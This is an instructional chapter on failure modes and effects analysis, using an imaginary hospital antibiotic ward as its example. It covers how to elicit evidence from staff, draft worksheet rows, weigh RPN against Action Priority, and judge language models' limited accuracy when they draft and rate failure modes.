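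Managers know why the work is organised as it is. A ward manager may know that one nurse does the late tablet round because a post has been vacant since spring, and that the hospital turned down a better medicine cabinet two years ago. Managers also know which risks the organisation has decided to accept, often without writing the decision down. They may not know about the small repairs and workarounds that keep the schedule going, since staff have no particular reason to report them. Managers who set staffing levels may also be reluctant to describe understaffing as a cause of failure.

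Without operators, the team has only an account of how the work ought to go, though operators may not know why a rule exists and may hide a workaround if they expect blame for it. In *Safer Type 1 Diabetes Care at Home*, the operators were parents who managed their children's insulin. The researchers brought them into the FMEA with clinic staff, wrote the materials at a third-grade reading level and had participants draft process maps before the two-hour meetings. Participants rated how often failures happened and how easily someone would notice them, while clinicians rated the severity. This division makes sense because parents know how often a glucose reading gets forgotten, and doctors know better what that could lead to.

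These questions would do for a first round of interviews:

| Ask | Question | What it helps fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | What must this part do, and how would you know it had stopped doing it? | Function |
| Designer | What did you assume about the user, the surroundings and the power supply? | Cause |
| Designer | What would you change if you had another six months? | Failure mode, cause |
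| Designer | What did you not test, and why? | Controls |
| Manager | What do people drop first when they are short of time or staff? | Failure mode |
| Manager | Which known problems have you decided to accept, and who agreed? | Cause, controls |
| Manager | What has changed in the past year? | Cause |
| Operator | Tell me about the last time this step went wrong. What happened next? | Failure mode, effect |
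| Operator | If this step did not happen at all, who would notice, and when? | Controls, detection |
| Operator | Out of the last 100 times, how many went wrong? What are the lowest and highest numbers you would believe? | Occurrence |
| Everyone | What have I not asked about, and who would disagree with you? | Any column |

The interviewer should ask about actual events before opinions, and should not show the process map at first. Simsekler, Kaya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating inputs of failure modes and effects analysis*, ran an FMEA with three people from an adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder service in England. A diagram of the system helped the participants cover all of it, but they followed it so closely that it kept them from imagining new risks. An interview can leave room for new risks and still cover the whole system by starting with open questions and then going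 through the map step by step.

### Why to interview people separately first

Expert elicitation is the collection of judgements from experts when data are scarce. Several established methods have people answer alone before they hear one another, because in a meeting estimates tend to move towards the first number mentioned, and a junior nurse may not want to contradict a senior doctor. If five people agree after hearing the same story together, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework also starts with individual judgements but then brings the experts together to discuss them.

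In *Application of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Improve the Quality* (2024), a Chinese study of the front page of electronic medical records, each expert first mapped the process and listed failures alone, to avoid interference from the others. The experts then met to combine the lists and add to them, and sent a questionnaire about causes to randomly selected doctors and record coders. At the British radiotherapy centre, team members rated 34 failure modes separately before their meeting. For half of the failure modes, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. The discussion showed that people had often been rating different events under the same name, some a severe but unlikely error and others a mild but frequent one. If they had started with a joint discussion, they might have agreed on a score without noticing this.

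Elicitation researchers also test their experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that includes questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. An FMEA team can do a simple version by asking each member for one figure that the team can look up. The team that estimated the rate of missing guidelines at 1 in 15,000 would have learned from a morning reviewing charts that its guesses about paperwork needed checking.

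Interviewing people separately doesn't reveal failures that they all overlook. Shebl's two teams worked separately, in different hospitals, and neither listed omitted doses as a failure mode. An FMEA therefore needs evidence from records and literature as well as interviews.

For each statement in the worksheet, the interviewer should note the speaker's role, the date, any supporting document, and whether the speaker saw the event, heard about it or worked it out. An entry might read: "Night nurse, 3 March. Saw two blank entries for the late round last month. February charts not yet checked." The interviewer should keep names in a separate list, because people who fear blame will stop talking. If two people disagree, both statements should stay in the record until someone finds evidence that settles the matter. Averaging them would hide the disagreement and might describe something that never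 happens.

### Tests and simulation

Some disagreements need an experiment to settle them. If the kettle's designer says the second cut-out will always act in time but a repairer remembers scorched bases, an engineer can hold the switch closed and see whether the cut-out acts before the base scorches. Tests are especially useful for checking effects and controls, which even a designer can be wrong about.

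Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis: An Experience from the E-Bike Domain*, compared a designer's expectations with a computer simulation. They had a model of an e-bike's motor, battery, sensors and speed controller, whose safety nobody had yet analysed. Two of the researchers listed 15 possible faults, and the designer of the controller scored each for plausibility, frequency and how critical it was. They dropped two that got the lowest score on everything. They built the other 13 into the model, and the designer corrected small inaccuracies in six of them. The designer then described what each fault would do, and the researchers ran the simulation. It agreed with the designer on eight faults and differed on five:

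| Fault | What the designer expected | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal from the sensor for the motor's position | Extremely high currents, and the motor stops | The simulation halted with an error |
| Position signal stuck at one value | Very high currents until the motor stops and stays still | Very high currents, but the speed swung up and down, and the controller overreacted when the fault cleared |
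| Noise on the controller's output | Large swings in the currents | Constant but slight swings |
| Controller's output too strong | The bike tries to accelerate when it has no need to | The output swung up and down during the fault, then returned to normal |
| Controller's output stuck at one value | The motor keeps accelerating | The speed alternated between very high and very low |

The results contradicted the designer outright only for the noisy position signal, and that was because of a bug in the model. The part that represents the power electronics could not handle a position of 0, because valid positions run from 1 to 6. The bug was worth fixing, but the result did not show what a real bike would do. In the other four cases the designer was partly right. The stuck controller output is probably the most useful case for an FMEA. The bike reached about 40 km/h, well above the European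 limit of 25 km/h for motor assistance, and then slowed sharply without any command from the rider. A worksheet based on the designer's answer would have included the acceleration but not the braking. However, the bike alternated between the two partly because the researchers had set the fault to switch on and off depending on the bike's speed.

The comparison involved one designer, who was also a co-author, and no physical bike, so "five out of 13" is a poor estimate of how often designers are wrong. It better supports the claim that writing down an expectation and then testing it reveals things that an interview alone would miss. Going through the faults one by one in the interviews also led the designer to think of others, in the battery and the power electronics, that had never come up during the design work. A simulation can't do this because it includes only the faults that somebody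 has put into it. The researchers also estimate that learning enough about the bike to design realistic faults for the simulation took six months.

### Which source for which column

Few teams can consult every source for every row. The table lists a reasonable source to start with for each column, and something to check it against if the row turns out to be important.

| Worksheet column | Best source | Check it against |
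|---|---|---|
| Function | Requirements and designer interviews | Observation of how people use it |
| Failure mode | Incident and repair records, operator interviews | Literature and earlier FMEAs |
| Cause | Examination of failed parts, interviews with operators and managers | Literature on the same mechanism |
| Local effect | Test or simulation | Designer's written expectation |
| End effect | Accident investigations and published cases | People who use the product or receive the service |
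| Controls | Designer and manager interviews | Observation and tests of whether they work |
| Severity | Studies of what happened to the people affected | Incident reports |
| Occurrence | Audits and repair counts with known exposure, handbooks for standard parts | Separate estimates from operators |
| Detection | Trials with deliberate faults | Records of how past failures came to light |

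## Listing the failure modes and tracing causes and effects

Once the team has the functions and evidence, it can fill in the main columns of the worksheet. It usually makes sense to start with the failure modes, then trace their effects outwards and their causes inwards.

This section uses the example of a hospital patient who gets gentamicin, one of the two antibiotics in Shebl's study, through a drip at set times. The example, including the ward, its rules and its figures, is imaginary and is not a guide to treatment.

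### Guide words

A **guide word** is a short prompt that turns a function into a possible failure. Chemical engineers use guide words in the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow or reverse flow. In an FMEA, six guide words are enough for most functions. The table applies them to this function: "The nurse gives the full dose of gentamicin into the patient's vein within 30 minutes of the time on the chart."

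| Guide word | Possible failure mode |
|---|---|
| Not done | Nurse does not give the dose |
| Partly done | Drip stops after half the dose |
| Done wrongly | Nurse gives the wrong amount |
| Too early | Nurse gives the dose two hours before it is due |
| Too late | Nurse gives the dose three hours after it is due |
| Done when not wanted | Nurse gives a dose after the doctor has stopped the treatment |

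The team should ask about "done wrongly" for each detail in the function, because asking only once is too broad. Here, this also identifies the wrong drug, the wrong patient and the wrong route into the body. "Done when not wanted" is easy to forget because the flowchart has no step for a moment when nothing should happen.

Guide words make a team ask obvious questions that it might otherwise skip. Shebl's two teams thought of late doses but not omitted ones, which would have been hard to overlook if the teams had been required to consider "not done" for every function. But guide words don't help with a function that is missing from the map, because the team never applies them to it.

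Five steps and six prompts produce 30 questions, but usually far fewer than 30 rows. Some questions have no believable answer, and the team can simply note that it considered them. Some answers overlap and can share a row. For example, a nurse who reads the chart late will give the dose late, so the first failure is a cause of the second.

### From failure mode to effects and causes

To find the effects, the team keeps asking what happens next until it reaches the person or system at the end of the chain. It should do this even if an existing control would normally interrupt the chain, because it records controls in a separate column.

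To find the causes of a failure, the team keeps asking why it happened. Suppose a nurse did not give a dose because the patient had just arrived from another ward. Each ward thought the other had given it, because the transfer form has no space for the time of the last dose. The team can stop there because somebody can change the form. Asking why the hospital chose that form would probably lead to answers too general to act on, such as "poor planning". If the chain of causes leaves the boundary of the analysis, the team records an interface and who is responsible for the other side.

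*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a row about the motor that raises a car window, taken from the car industry's handbook. The failure mode is that the part switching current between the motor's coils sometimes connects the wrong ones. The cause, one level down, is that the body holding the carbon brushes in place bends. The effect, one level up, is that the motor turns too slowly and with too little force. The handbook gives each of these three items its own function, so each entry in the chain is a failure of a particular function. A team can test its own chains by naming the function each entry violates. If nobody can name one, the entry is probably in the wrong column, or a link is missing.

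According to Younus and colleagues, the IEC standard starts with component failures and follows them upwards, while the car handbook starts with failures of the whole system and works down to the parts. Working down can begin earlier, when changes are cheaper.

Here are three rows for the antibiotic, turned on their side and without the ratings and actions that a team adds later:

| Column | Omitted dose | Outdated weight | Ignored blood result |
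|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Give the full dose within 30 minutes of the time on the chart | Calculate the dose from a weight no more than three days old | Change or withhold the next dose if the blood level is too high |
| Failure mode | Nurse does not give the dose | Doctor calculates the dose from an older weight | Nobody changes or withholds the next dose |
| Cause | Patient changes wards, and the transfer form has no space for the last dose | Prescribing screen fills in the weight from the patient's last admission | Result arrives after the day doctor leaves, and the handover sheet does not list results still to come |
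| Local effect | Patient misses one dose | Dose is too large for a patient who has lost weight | Patient gets another full dose |
| Next-level effect | Too little drug in the blood to control the infection | Drug builds up in the blood | Blood level rises further |
| Final effect | Infection worsens and may become life-threatening | Damage to the kidneys or hearing | Damage to the kidneys or hearing, possibly permanent |
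| Current controls | Night nurse looks for blank boxes on every chart at midnight | Pharmacist checks new prescriptions on weekday mornings; blood test after the second dose | Laboratory telephones the ward about very high levels; pharmacist reviews results on weekday mornings |

If a patient had gone from 80 kg to 65 kg since the last admission, a doctor using the outdated weight at 5 mg per kilogram would prescribe 400 mg instead of 325 mg, which is 23 per cent too much. A patient who had gained weight would get too little, and the final effect would be an uncontrolled infection. That chain needs a separate row because a low dose that looks harmless needs different controls from a toxic one.

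Most of these controls detect a failure after it has happened. The midnight check, for instance, can find a dose missed at ten o'clock, but it does not prevent misunderstandings between the two wards.

### Common drafting mistakes

A team that lists "old weight in the record" as a failure mode has listed a cause instead. The old weight may do no harm for years if the doctor weighs the patient before prescribing. A quick test is whether the function could still succeed with the entry true. If so, the entry is a cause. As with the kettle switch, the answer depends on the step under analysis. Using an outdated weight is a failure mode of the calculation but a cause of a wrong dose later.

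"Human error" is a poor place to end a chain of causes. It tends to appear in many rows with the same remedy, reminding or retraining staff. The team should ask why a careful person might have done the same thing. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) analyses software that plans radiotherapy. Its worksheet gives "operator error" as the cause of the highest-scoring failure, a skipped quality check. The paper's discussion gives a better cause, which is that users assume the software or a colleague has already done the check. A hospital can act on that by naming the person who does the check.

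Teams also mistakenly list planned controls as existing ones. If the hospital intends to buy a prescribing screen that requires a fresh weight, the screen belongs among the actions until staff are using it. Signs of this mistake include future tense in the controls column and a control that nobody on the ward can demonstrate. Counting the planned screen as a control makes the failure look rarer or easier to catch than it currently is, so the failure may rank too low for anyone to insist on buying the screen.

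A row can also combine several causes, usually with the words "or", "various" or "etc." An example is "Dose omitted because of a ward transfer, empty stock or a blocked drip". A better transfer form would deal with only one of these causes, but somebody might then close the whole row. The team should give each cause its own row and copy the failure mode and effects across. This is tedious and makes the worksheet longer, but it shows which causes have no control.

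### Combined failures and common causes

Each row normally assumes that one thing fails and everything else works. The antibiotic example breaks this assumption. The blood test is a control for the outdated weight in the second row, but it protects the patient only if somebody acts on the result. In the third row nobody does, which disables that control. Someone reading the rows one at a time would think the patient in the second row was protected and might miss the connection.

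A **common cause** is a single event or condition that produces several failures or defeats several controls. In the kettle, a power surge might weld the contacts of both the switch and the second cut-out. On the ward, the pharmacist is absent at the weekend, which affects two rows of the table, and fewer doctors may be available to read results.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the pharmacist's check misses one wrong dose in ten, and staff fail to act on one high result in 20. If the lapses are independent, both controls fail for one wrong dose in 200. Now suppose the averages are the same but every lapse happens at a weekend. The pharmacist then misses 35 per cent of weekend errors and staff fail to act on 17.5 per cent of high weekend results, so both controls fail for about 6 per cent of weekend errors. Since two-sevenths of errors fall at weekends, both controls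 fail for about one wrong dose in 57 overall, three and a half times as many as before.

Younus and colleagues report that FMEAs often miss unexpected interactions between components, and also risks at the interfaces between engineering disciplines. A few additions make such failures easier to find:

- Give each important control its own row, since a control also has a function and can fail to perform it.
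- List what the rows share, such as staff, power, software, suppliers and time of day. For each item, ask which rows would fail together if it were missing.
- Draw a fault tree for the worst final effects. For kidney damage, one branch would join an outdated weight, a missed pharmacy check and an ignored blood result with "and".
- Use STPA where people or devices could cause harm by acting correctly at the same time. For example, a doctor might halve the next dose because of a high result while a pharmacist delays it for the same reason. Each response is sensible, but together they may leave the infection untreated.

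These additions take time, so most teams will want to reserve the fault tree and STPA for the effects they most need to prevent.

### How well language models write the list

A language model can produce a plausible list of failure modes in minutes, which appeals to teams that would otherwise need several meetings. Researchers have begun to compare these lists with experts' work.

Nair and colleagues used language models to extend an existing analysis. Experts had already done two FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the radiotherapy software mentioned above, and found 68 failure modes in the first and 290 in the second. Team members then chose among four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, phi4-reasoning and OSS-120B. Each person wrote their own prompts, and some gave the model the user manual. The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected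 44 as too vague, implausible or outside the process, removed 67 as duplicates, and kept 79 as new.

The experts gave only three of the 79 failure modes an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in one of the earlier studies. All three concerned responsibility: somebody skips a quality check, people silently leave the job to others, and nobody has the job of validating the outlines the software draws on a scan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

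The 79 are useful leads, but probably not all of them are new failures. The highest-scoring one resembles an entry in the second expert FMEA, "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count it as new because the check is skipped for a different reason, but that makes it a new cause of a known failure mode. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who spent the same hours looking again without a model, and they might have found new failures too. Because the team removed failures it already knew about, the result doesn't show how many of those the models would have missed working alone.

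A smaller comparison, by Faught, Klages and colleagues in *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, comes closer to that question. Six medical physicists listed 22 failure modes that could occur if their department used a language model as an adviser on policies and guidelines. The researchers then gave a model 32 professional guidance reports and had it list ten failure modes for the same use. Six matched the physicists' list. The model's list lacked the physicists' other 16, but a list of ten could not have covered all 22. The model's other four may be errors or real failures that the physicists overlooked.

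Only one of the 22 failure modes appeared on all six of the physicists' lists, and 11 appeared on just one list each. A model that misses most of a group's combined list may therefore be no worse than one member of the group, but it is a poor substitute for the whole group.

Models can also draft FMEAs from diagrams. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested general-purpose models on diagrams of car systems. Judged against an expert's answers, the models were 92 per cent accurate at extracting signals and categorising components. That figure measures how well they read a diagram, which is easier than thinking of what could fail. Poor diagrams made the results much worse, and the models could not reliably propose new ways to detect failures.

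Results from related methods have been weaker. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two studies. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. In an STPA study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Many of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may have fallen since. The earliest complaints were about depth as much as accuracy. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams showed safety professionals FMEA tables and advice that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in November 2023 for six consumer products. ChatGPT did best at brainstorming, but the professionals found errors and inconsistencies, and thought much of the advice was generic.

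### Why the models' ratings need more caution

Models seem less dependable at rating failures than at suggesting them. In the radiotherapy study, the experts rated the 79 new failure modes together without looking at the models' scores. The averages were far apart:

| Average rating | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

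Part of the gap comes from the method, because the team kept the higher RPN when two models scored the same failure differently. Consistently high scores would still rank the failures in the right order, but these did not. Nair and colleagues measured the agreement in ranking with a concordance index, which is roughly the proportion of pairs in which both sides rank the same failure higher. The index was 0.53, which they call modest agreement, although random ranking would give 0.5.

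Other results look better. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report 70 to 90 per cent accuracy for the three ratings, though that figure depends on how close a rating must be to count as accurate. In the study by Faught and colleagues, the model's RPNs for the six matching failures differed from the physicists' by 0 to 144, but the model and the physicists agreed on which of the six were above 125. That agreement is weak evidence because there were so few failures and most were above 125.

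*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found a related problem in systems-engineering documents other than FMEAs. Compared with expert documents, the best model-written ones had faults that included unsupported estimates and too much specification. In a worksheet, an occurrence rating of 3 looks the same whether it came from an audit or a model's guess, so the team should replace any model-written rating that has no source with its own.

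### Who should go first, and what people must check

Siddique argues that having a model draft the worksheet for engineers to review can make the analysis worse, because the draft narrows what the reviewers think about. They check the rows in front of them instead of looking for missing ones, and they doubt a hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time allowed for review.

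Siddique puts assumed numbers on this. Suppose a person working alone finds 85 per cent of the failures and a model finds 65 per cent. Under his assumptions, a person who reviews the model's draft finds 68 per cent, fewer than without the model. If the person lists failures first and the model then looks for gaps, together they find 90 per cent. Siddique acknowledges that these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the effects in real safety work.

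The example also cuts the reviewer's time by 40 per cent but not the time of the person who goes first. If both get the same cut, his formulas give about 67 per cent for the person who goes first, almost the same as for the reviewer. By these formulas, going first helps only if the team keeps its time. It still makes sense for people to make their own list before they see the model's, for the same reason that the team interviews people separately. The model can then use the functions and guide words to suggest what is missing.

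For every suggestion the team keeps, people should check which function the failure violates, whether its cause exists in their own system, and whether it repeats an existing row in other words. Controls need particular care because a model's suggestions can't reliably reflect what happens on a ward unless someone supplies that information. A model might reasonably list a pharmacist's check as a control for the outdated weight, but someone who works there has to add that the pharmacist is away at weekends. The worksheet should also record which rows came from a model and who confirmed them, since a finished table looks the same whether people thought about the failures or only corrected the wording.

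## Rating and ranking the failures

A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, too many for a team to act on at once. Teams traditionally decide where to start by ranking the rows by RPN, the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. This is quick, but it implies more precision than the ratings can support, and several alternatives are now in use.

### The three scales

Each rating needs an anchor, a written description of when to use it. Here are sample anchors for the imaginary antibiotic ward. The occurrence anchors for 5 and 8 match those in the study by Shebl and colleagues, and the rest are invented.

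| Rating | Severity: harm to the patient | Occurrence on the ward | Detection: does anyone catch it before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Less than once in ten years | Always |
| 3 | Extra checks, but no injury | Once in three years | Usually |
| 5 | Minor injury that needs treatment | Once in six months | About half the time |
| 8 | Serious injury that may take months to heal | Once a month | Rarely |
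| 10 | Death | Every day | Never |

Severity anchors have to suit the product. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* describes severity by how customers react. A 2 or 3 is a slight annoyance, and a 7 or 8 is roughly a product that doesn't work, such as a kettle that never heats. For a factory process, VDA QMC has teams consider the effects on their own plant, on the plant that receives the parts and on the end user, if known. A badly made part can then get a high severity rating for stopping an assembly line, even if it never reaches a driver.

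The team also has to decide whether to rate the worst outcome or the usual one. The Department of Defense rated the worst potential consequence. A missed antibiotic dose might get a 10 under that rule because an uncontrolled infection can kill, even though most patients who miss one dose recover. Either rule can work if the team applies it to every row. The team should base its ratings on what happened to people after the same failure.

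Occurrence ratings should come from counts with a known exposure. Anchors in calendar time, like the ones above, leave out the exposure, so a ward that doubles its number of patients may need higher ratings even if staff are just as careful as before. The anchors also have to cover the range of frequencies at which the failures occur. O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables* gives a 3 for "sometimes", a 5 for "half the time" and a 10 for "always". That scale might suit frequent failures such as printer jams, but nearly all serious hospital errors would get a 1, 2 or 3.

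Detection ratings should come from trials or records. To rate the midnight check for blank boxes, for example, a pharmacist could go through last month's charts and count how many missed doses the night nurse had noticed. The failure must also be noticed in time. A kitchen fire reveals that the kettle switch has stuck, but too late to count as detection. In a car design, detection usually means a test before production. AIAG's errata sheet for the 2019 handbook changes the description of a detection rating of 7, but both versions depend on whether the test method is proven and whether the result would come in time to change the production tools.

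The detection scale causes the most confusion because **a high rating means the failure is hard to detect**, and people naturally want to give a good inspection a high score. Barsalou (2022) makes this mistake in one sentence of *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, giving high values to a high chance of detection, but elsewhere correctly treats a 2 as excellent detection and a 10 as little or none. It helps to label the column "difficulty of detection" and to print the anchors on every worksheet.

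### Rating the antibiotic rows

Suppose the team gives the three antibiotic rows these ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted dose | 7 | 8 | 6 | 336 |
| Ignored blood result | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Outdated weight | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |

The team gives the omitted dose a 7 for severity, based on a bad but believable outcome (a worse infection and a longer stay) rather than the worst possible one. They give it an 8 for occurrence because a dose is missed after a ward transfer about once a month. Detection gets a 6 because the midnight check finds a missed evening dose within hours, but finds a missed morning dose only after most of the day has passed.

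The outdated weight gets a severity rating of 8 because it could damage the kidneys or hearing. This error happens about once a year, and the pharmacist and the blood test catch about half of these errors in time. The ignored blood result gets a 9 for severity because the damage is more likely to be permanent, though this failure happens only about once in three years. Its detection rating is 6 because the laboratory telephones the ward only about very high levels.

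By RPN, the omitted dose is clearly first and the other two are almost level. Small changes to the method rearrange the list:

| Method | Omitted dose | Ignored blood result | Outdated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN as rated | **336** | 162 | 160 |
| RPN with detection of the outdated weight raised from 5 to 6 | **336** | 162 | 192 |
| RPN with the detection scale reversed | **280** | 135 | 192 |
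| Severity alone | 7 | **9** | 8 |

Raising one detection rating by one point moves the outdated weight from third place to second. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much about how often a pharmacist catches an error.

Reversing the detection scale, so that 10 becomes 1, 9 becomes 2 and so on, also swaps the last two rows. The effect is modest here because all three detection ratings are near the middle of the scale. Reversal distorts the ranking most for failures that nobody can detect. If the ignored blood result were undetectable, its RPN would be 9 × 3 × 10 = 270 on the correct scale but 27 on the reversed one.

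Ranking by severity puts the ignored blood result first and the omitted dose last. A team that wants to prevent permanent injury might prefer this order, while one that wants to reduce the number of errors might prefer the RPN order. The severity order depends on the rule for rating severity. If the team had rated each failure by its worst outcome, the omitted dose might have scored 10 and come first under both methods.

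### What is wrong with the RPN

Engineers have criticised the RPN for decades. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl and colleagues set out four objections by Bowles, an engineering critic, some more serious than others.

The most basic objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between steps. A failure rated 8 for occurrence happens more often than one rated 4, but not twice as often. On the scale that Shebl and colleagues describe, an 8 is once a month and a 9 is once every three or four days. The frequency rises eightfold or ninefold in that step, but the RPN rises by only an eighth. On the antibiotic ward, doses go missing about 36 times as often as staff ignore a blood result, but the ratings of 8 and 3 differ by a factor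 of less than three.

Only the order of the ratings matters on an ordinal scale, so another hospital could reasonably rate "once in three years" a 2 instead of a 3. The RPN of the ignored blood result would then drop from 162 to 108, even though nothing on the ward had changed.

The second objection is that failures with the same RPN can carry very different risks. Barsalou compares two failures that each have an RPN of 120 and an occurrence of 6. One has a severity of 10 and a detection of 2, so it could kill someone, but a good control usually catches it. The other has a severity of 2 and a detection of 10, so customers barely notice it, but no inspection finds it. Few engineers would consider the two equally urgent. Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations.

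Because an RPN is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, 88 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur as RPNs. No multiple of 11 can appear, for instance, and the next value below 1,000 is 900. These gaps matter less if the team only wants to rank failures, since a ranking can be correct even with large gaps between scores. They become a serious problem when people treat differences between scores as amounts of risk, for example by reporting that an action "cut risk by 100 points".

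The last objection is that an extra point of severity adds least to the RPN when a failure is rare and easy to catch, which describes many of the accidents engineers worry about most. Each extra point raises the RPN by the product of the other two ratings, which is 48 for the omitted dose but only 18 for the ignored blood result.

Each of the three antibiotic failures is rated worse than each of the others on at least one scale, so the ratings alone can't put any two of them in order. Somebody has to decide how to trade one scale against another, such as how much extra frequency outweighs a more serious injury. Bowles makes a similar point, that comparing RPNs generally requires some estimate of costs. Multiplying the ratings also sets this trade-off, but the team never discusses it.

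### Is it good enough for a rough sort?

People who keep using the RPN can reply that they only need to separate a few urgent rows from hundreds of minor ones, and that a crude score everyone understands may do that well enough.

To test this on the antibiotic rows, suppose each of the nine ratings is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low. The omitted dose then has the highest RPN in more than 96 per cent of the possible combinations. The ignored blood result scores higher than the outdated weight in 49 per cent and lower in 48 per cent, with ties in the rest. The team can therefore trust the gap between 336 and the other two scores, but should treat 162 and 160 as equal.

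This is a fairly good result for the RPN, but assuming errors of only one point is optimistic, since members of the British radiotherapy team sometimes differed by more than five. More importantly, the test shows only that the order is robust to small rating errors, not that the omitted dose is the greatest risk. Ranking by severity would still put it last.

The RPN is therefore acceptable for a first sort if the team treats nearby scores as ties and separately reviews every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. It is a poor basis for a cut-off. Barsalou notes that some customers require suppliers to act on every RPN above a threshold, although the quality literature advises against it. With a threshold of 150, someone could take the outdated weight off the list by changing its detection rating from 5 to 4, which would lower the RPN to 128 without making any patient safer.

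### The military criticality number

The Department of Defense used measured failure rates where it could. Its criticality number for one failure mode is:

**C = β × α × λ × t**

- **β** (beta) is the probability that the failure mode, once it happens, causes a loss of the stated severity.
- **α** (alpha) is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form. If the analyst lists every failure mode of a part, the fractions add up to 1.
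- **λ** (lambda) is the part's failure rate, usually per hour.
- **t** is the operating time in hours, or the number of operating cycles.

Suppose a valve on a satellite fails twice in a million hours, a rate of 0.000002 per hour. Thirty per cent of its failures leave it stuck shut, and half of those end the mission. For 1,000 hours of operation, C = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.0003. If 10,000 such satellites flew the mission, about three would be lost because of a stuck valve.

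Unlike an RPN, this number has a meaning outside the worksheet, and someone could in principle check it against experience. Its factors can be multiplied because rates, fractions and times have equal steps and a true zero. The formula also uses β to separate how often a failure happens from how often it causes the loss in question. The RPN has no equivalent, so a team that rates the worst outcome of an omitted dose and multiplies it by the frequency of all omitted doses treats every missed dose as a potential death.

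The result is still only as reliable as its inputs. The Department let analysts choose β by judgement within broad bands. For a "probable" loss, β could be anything between 0.1 and 1, and that choice alone can change C almost tenfold. The Department's worked example starts with a rate of 0.1 failures per million hours, then multiplies it by 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality, giving 7.2, or 72 times the base rate. The standard warns that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgements and should be used only to indicate relative priorities.

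Another limit, noted by the software supplier ReliaSoft, is that the formula assumes a constant failure rate, which parts that wear out don't have. DSI International, also a software supplier, notes that criticality numbers can't be compared across severity classes. For example, a C of 0.0003 for losing a satellite is worse than a C of 0.003 for an unscheduled repair.

The Department handled this with a **criticality matrix**. One axis has four severity categories, from minor (an unscheduled repair) to catastrophic (a possible death or the loss of the whole weapon system). The other has either C or five levels of probability, from "extremely unlikely" to "frequent". Failures nearest the severe and frequent corner get attention first. The levels let a team use the matrix without failure-rate data, but a failure mode can count as "frequent" if it accounts for more than 20 per cent of an item's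 overall probability of failure, so even a part that almost never fails can have a "frequent" failure mode.

### Action Priority

The team looks up its three ratings in a table in the 2019 car-industry handbook to find the **action priority** (AP), which is High, Medium or Low. The table covers all 1,000 combinations of ratings and gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (AIAG and VDA, 2019). A High requires either an action or a strong written reason why the current controls are enough. A Medium should have one or the other, and a Low needs neither.

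Barsalou condenses the table into a small matrix. These are the parts that apply to the antibiotic rows:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 8–10 | High | High | **High** (omitted dose) | High |
| 7–8 | 4–5 | Medium | Medium | **Medium** (outdated weight) | High |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | **Medium** (ignored blood result) | High |

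The omitted dose is High and the other two are Medium, which is a fairer way to present scores of 162 and 160. Raising the detection rating of the outdated weight from 5 to 6 no longer changes the priorities. The table also distinguishes the two failures with an RPN of 120, rating the potentially fatal one High and the nuisance Low.

Looking up ordinal ratings in a table is mathematically sound because it uses only their order. In *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance*, Levinson (2020) welcomes the change to a qualitative method because it overcomes a major drawback of the old one. Whoever writes the table still has to weigh severity against frequency, but anyone can now see those trade-offs and dispute them.

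However, a small difference in one rating can change the result. In the last row, detection ratings of 4, 5 and 7 give Low, Medium and High, so a team that is unsure by a couple of points could defend any of the three. An occurrence rating of 1 makes every row Low, even with a severity and detection of 10. This makes sense if the failure can't happen, but a team that writes 1 because it has never heard of such a case may dismiss a fatal failure that nobody would detect beforehand.

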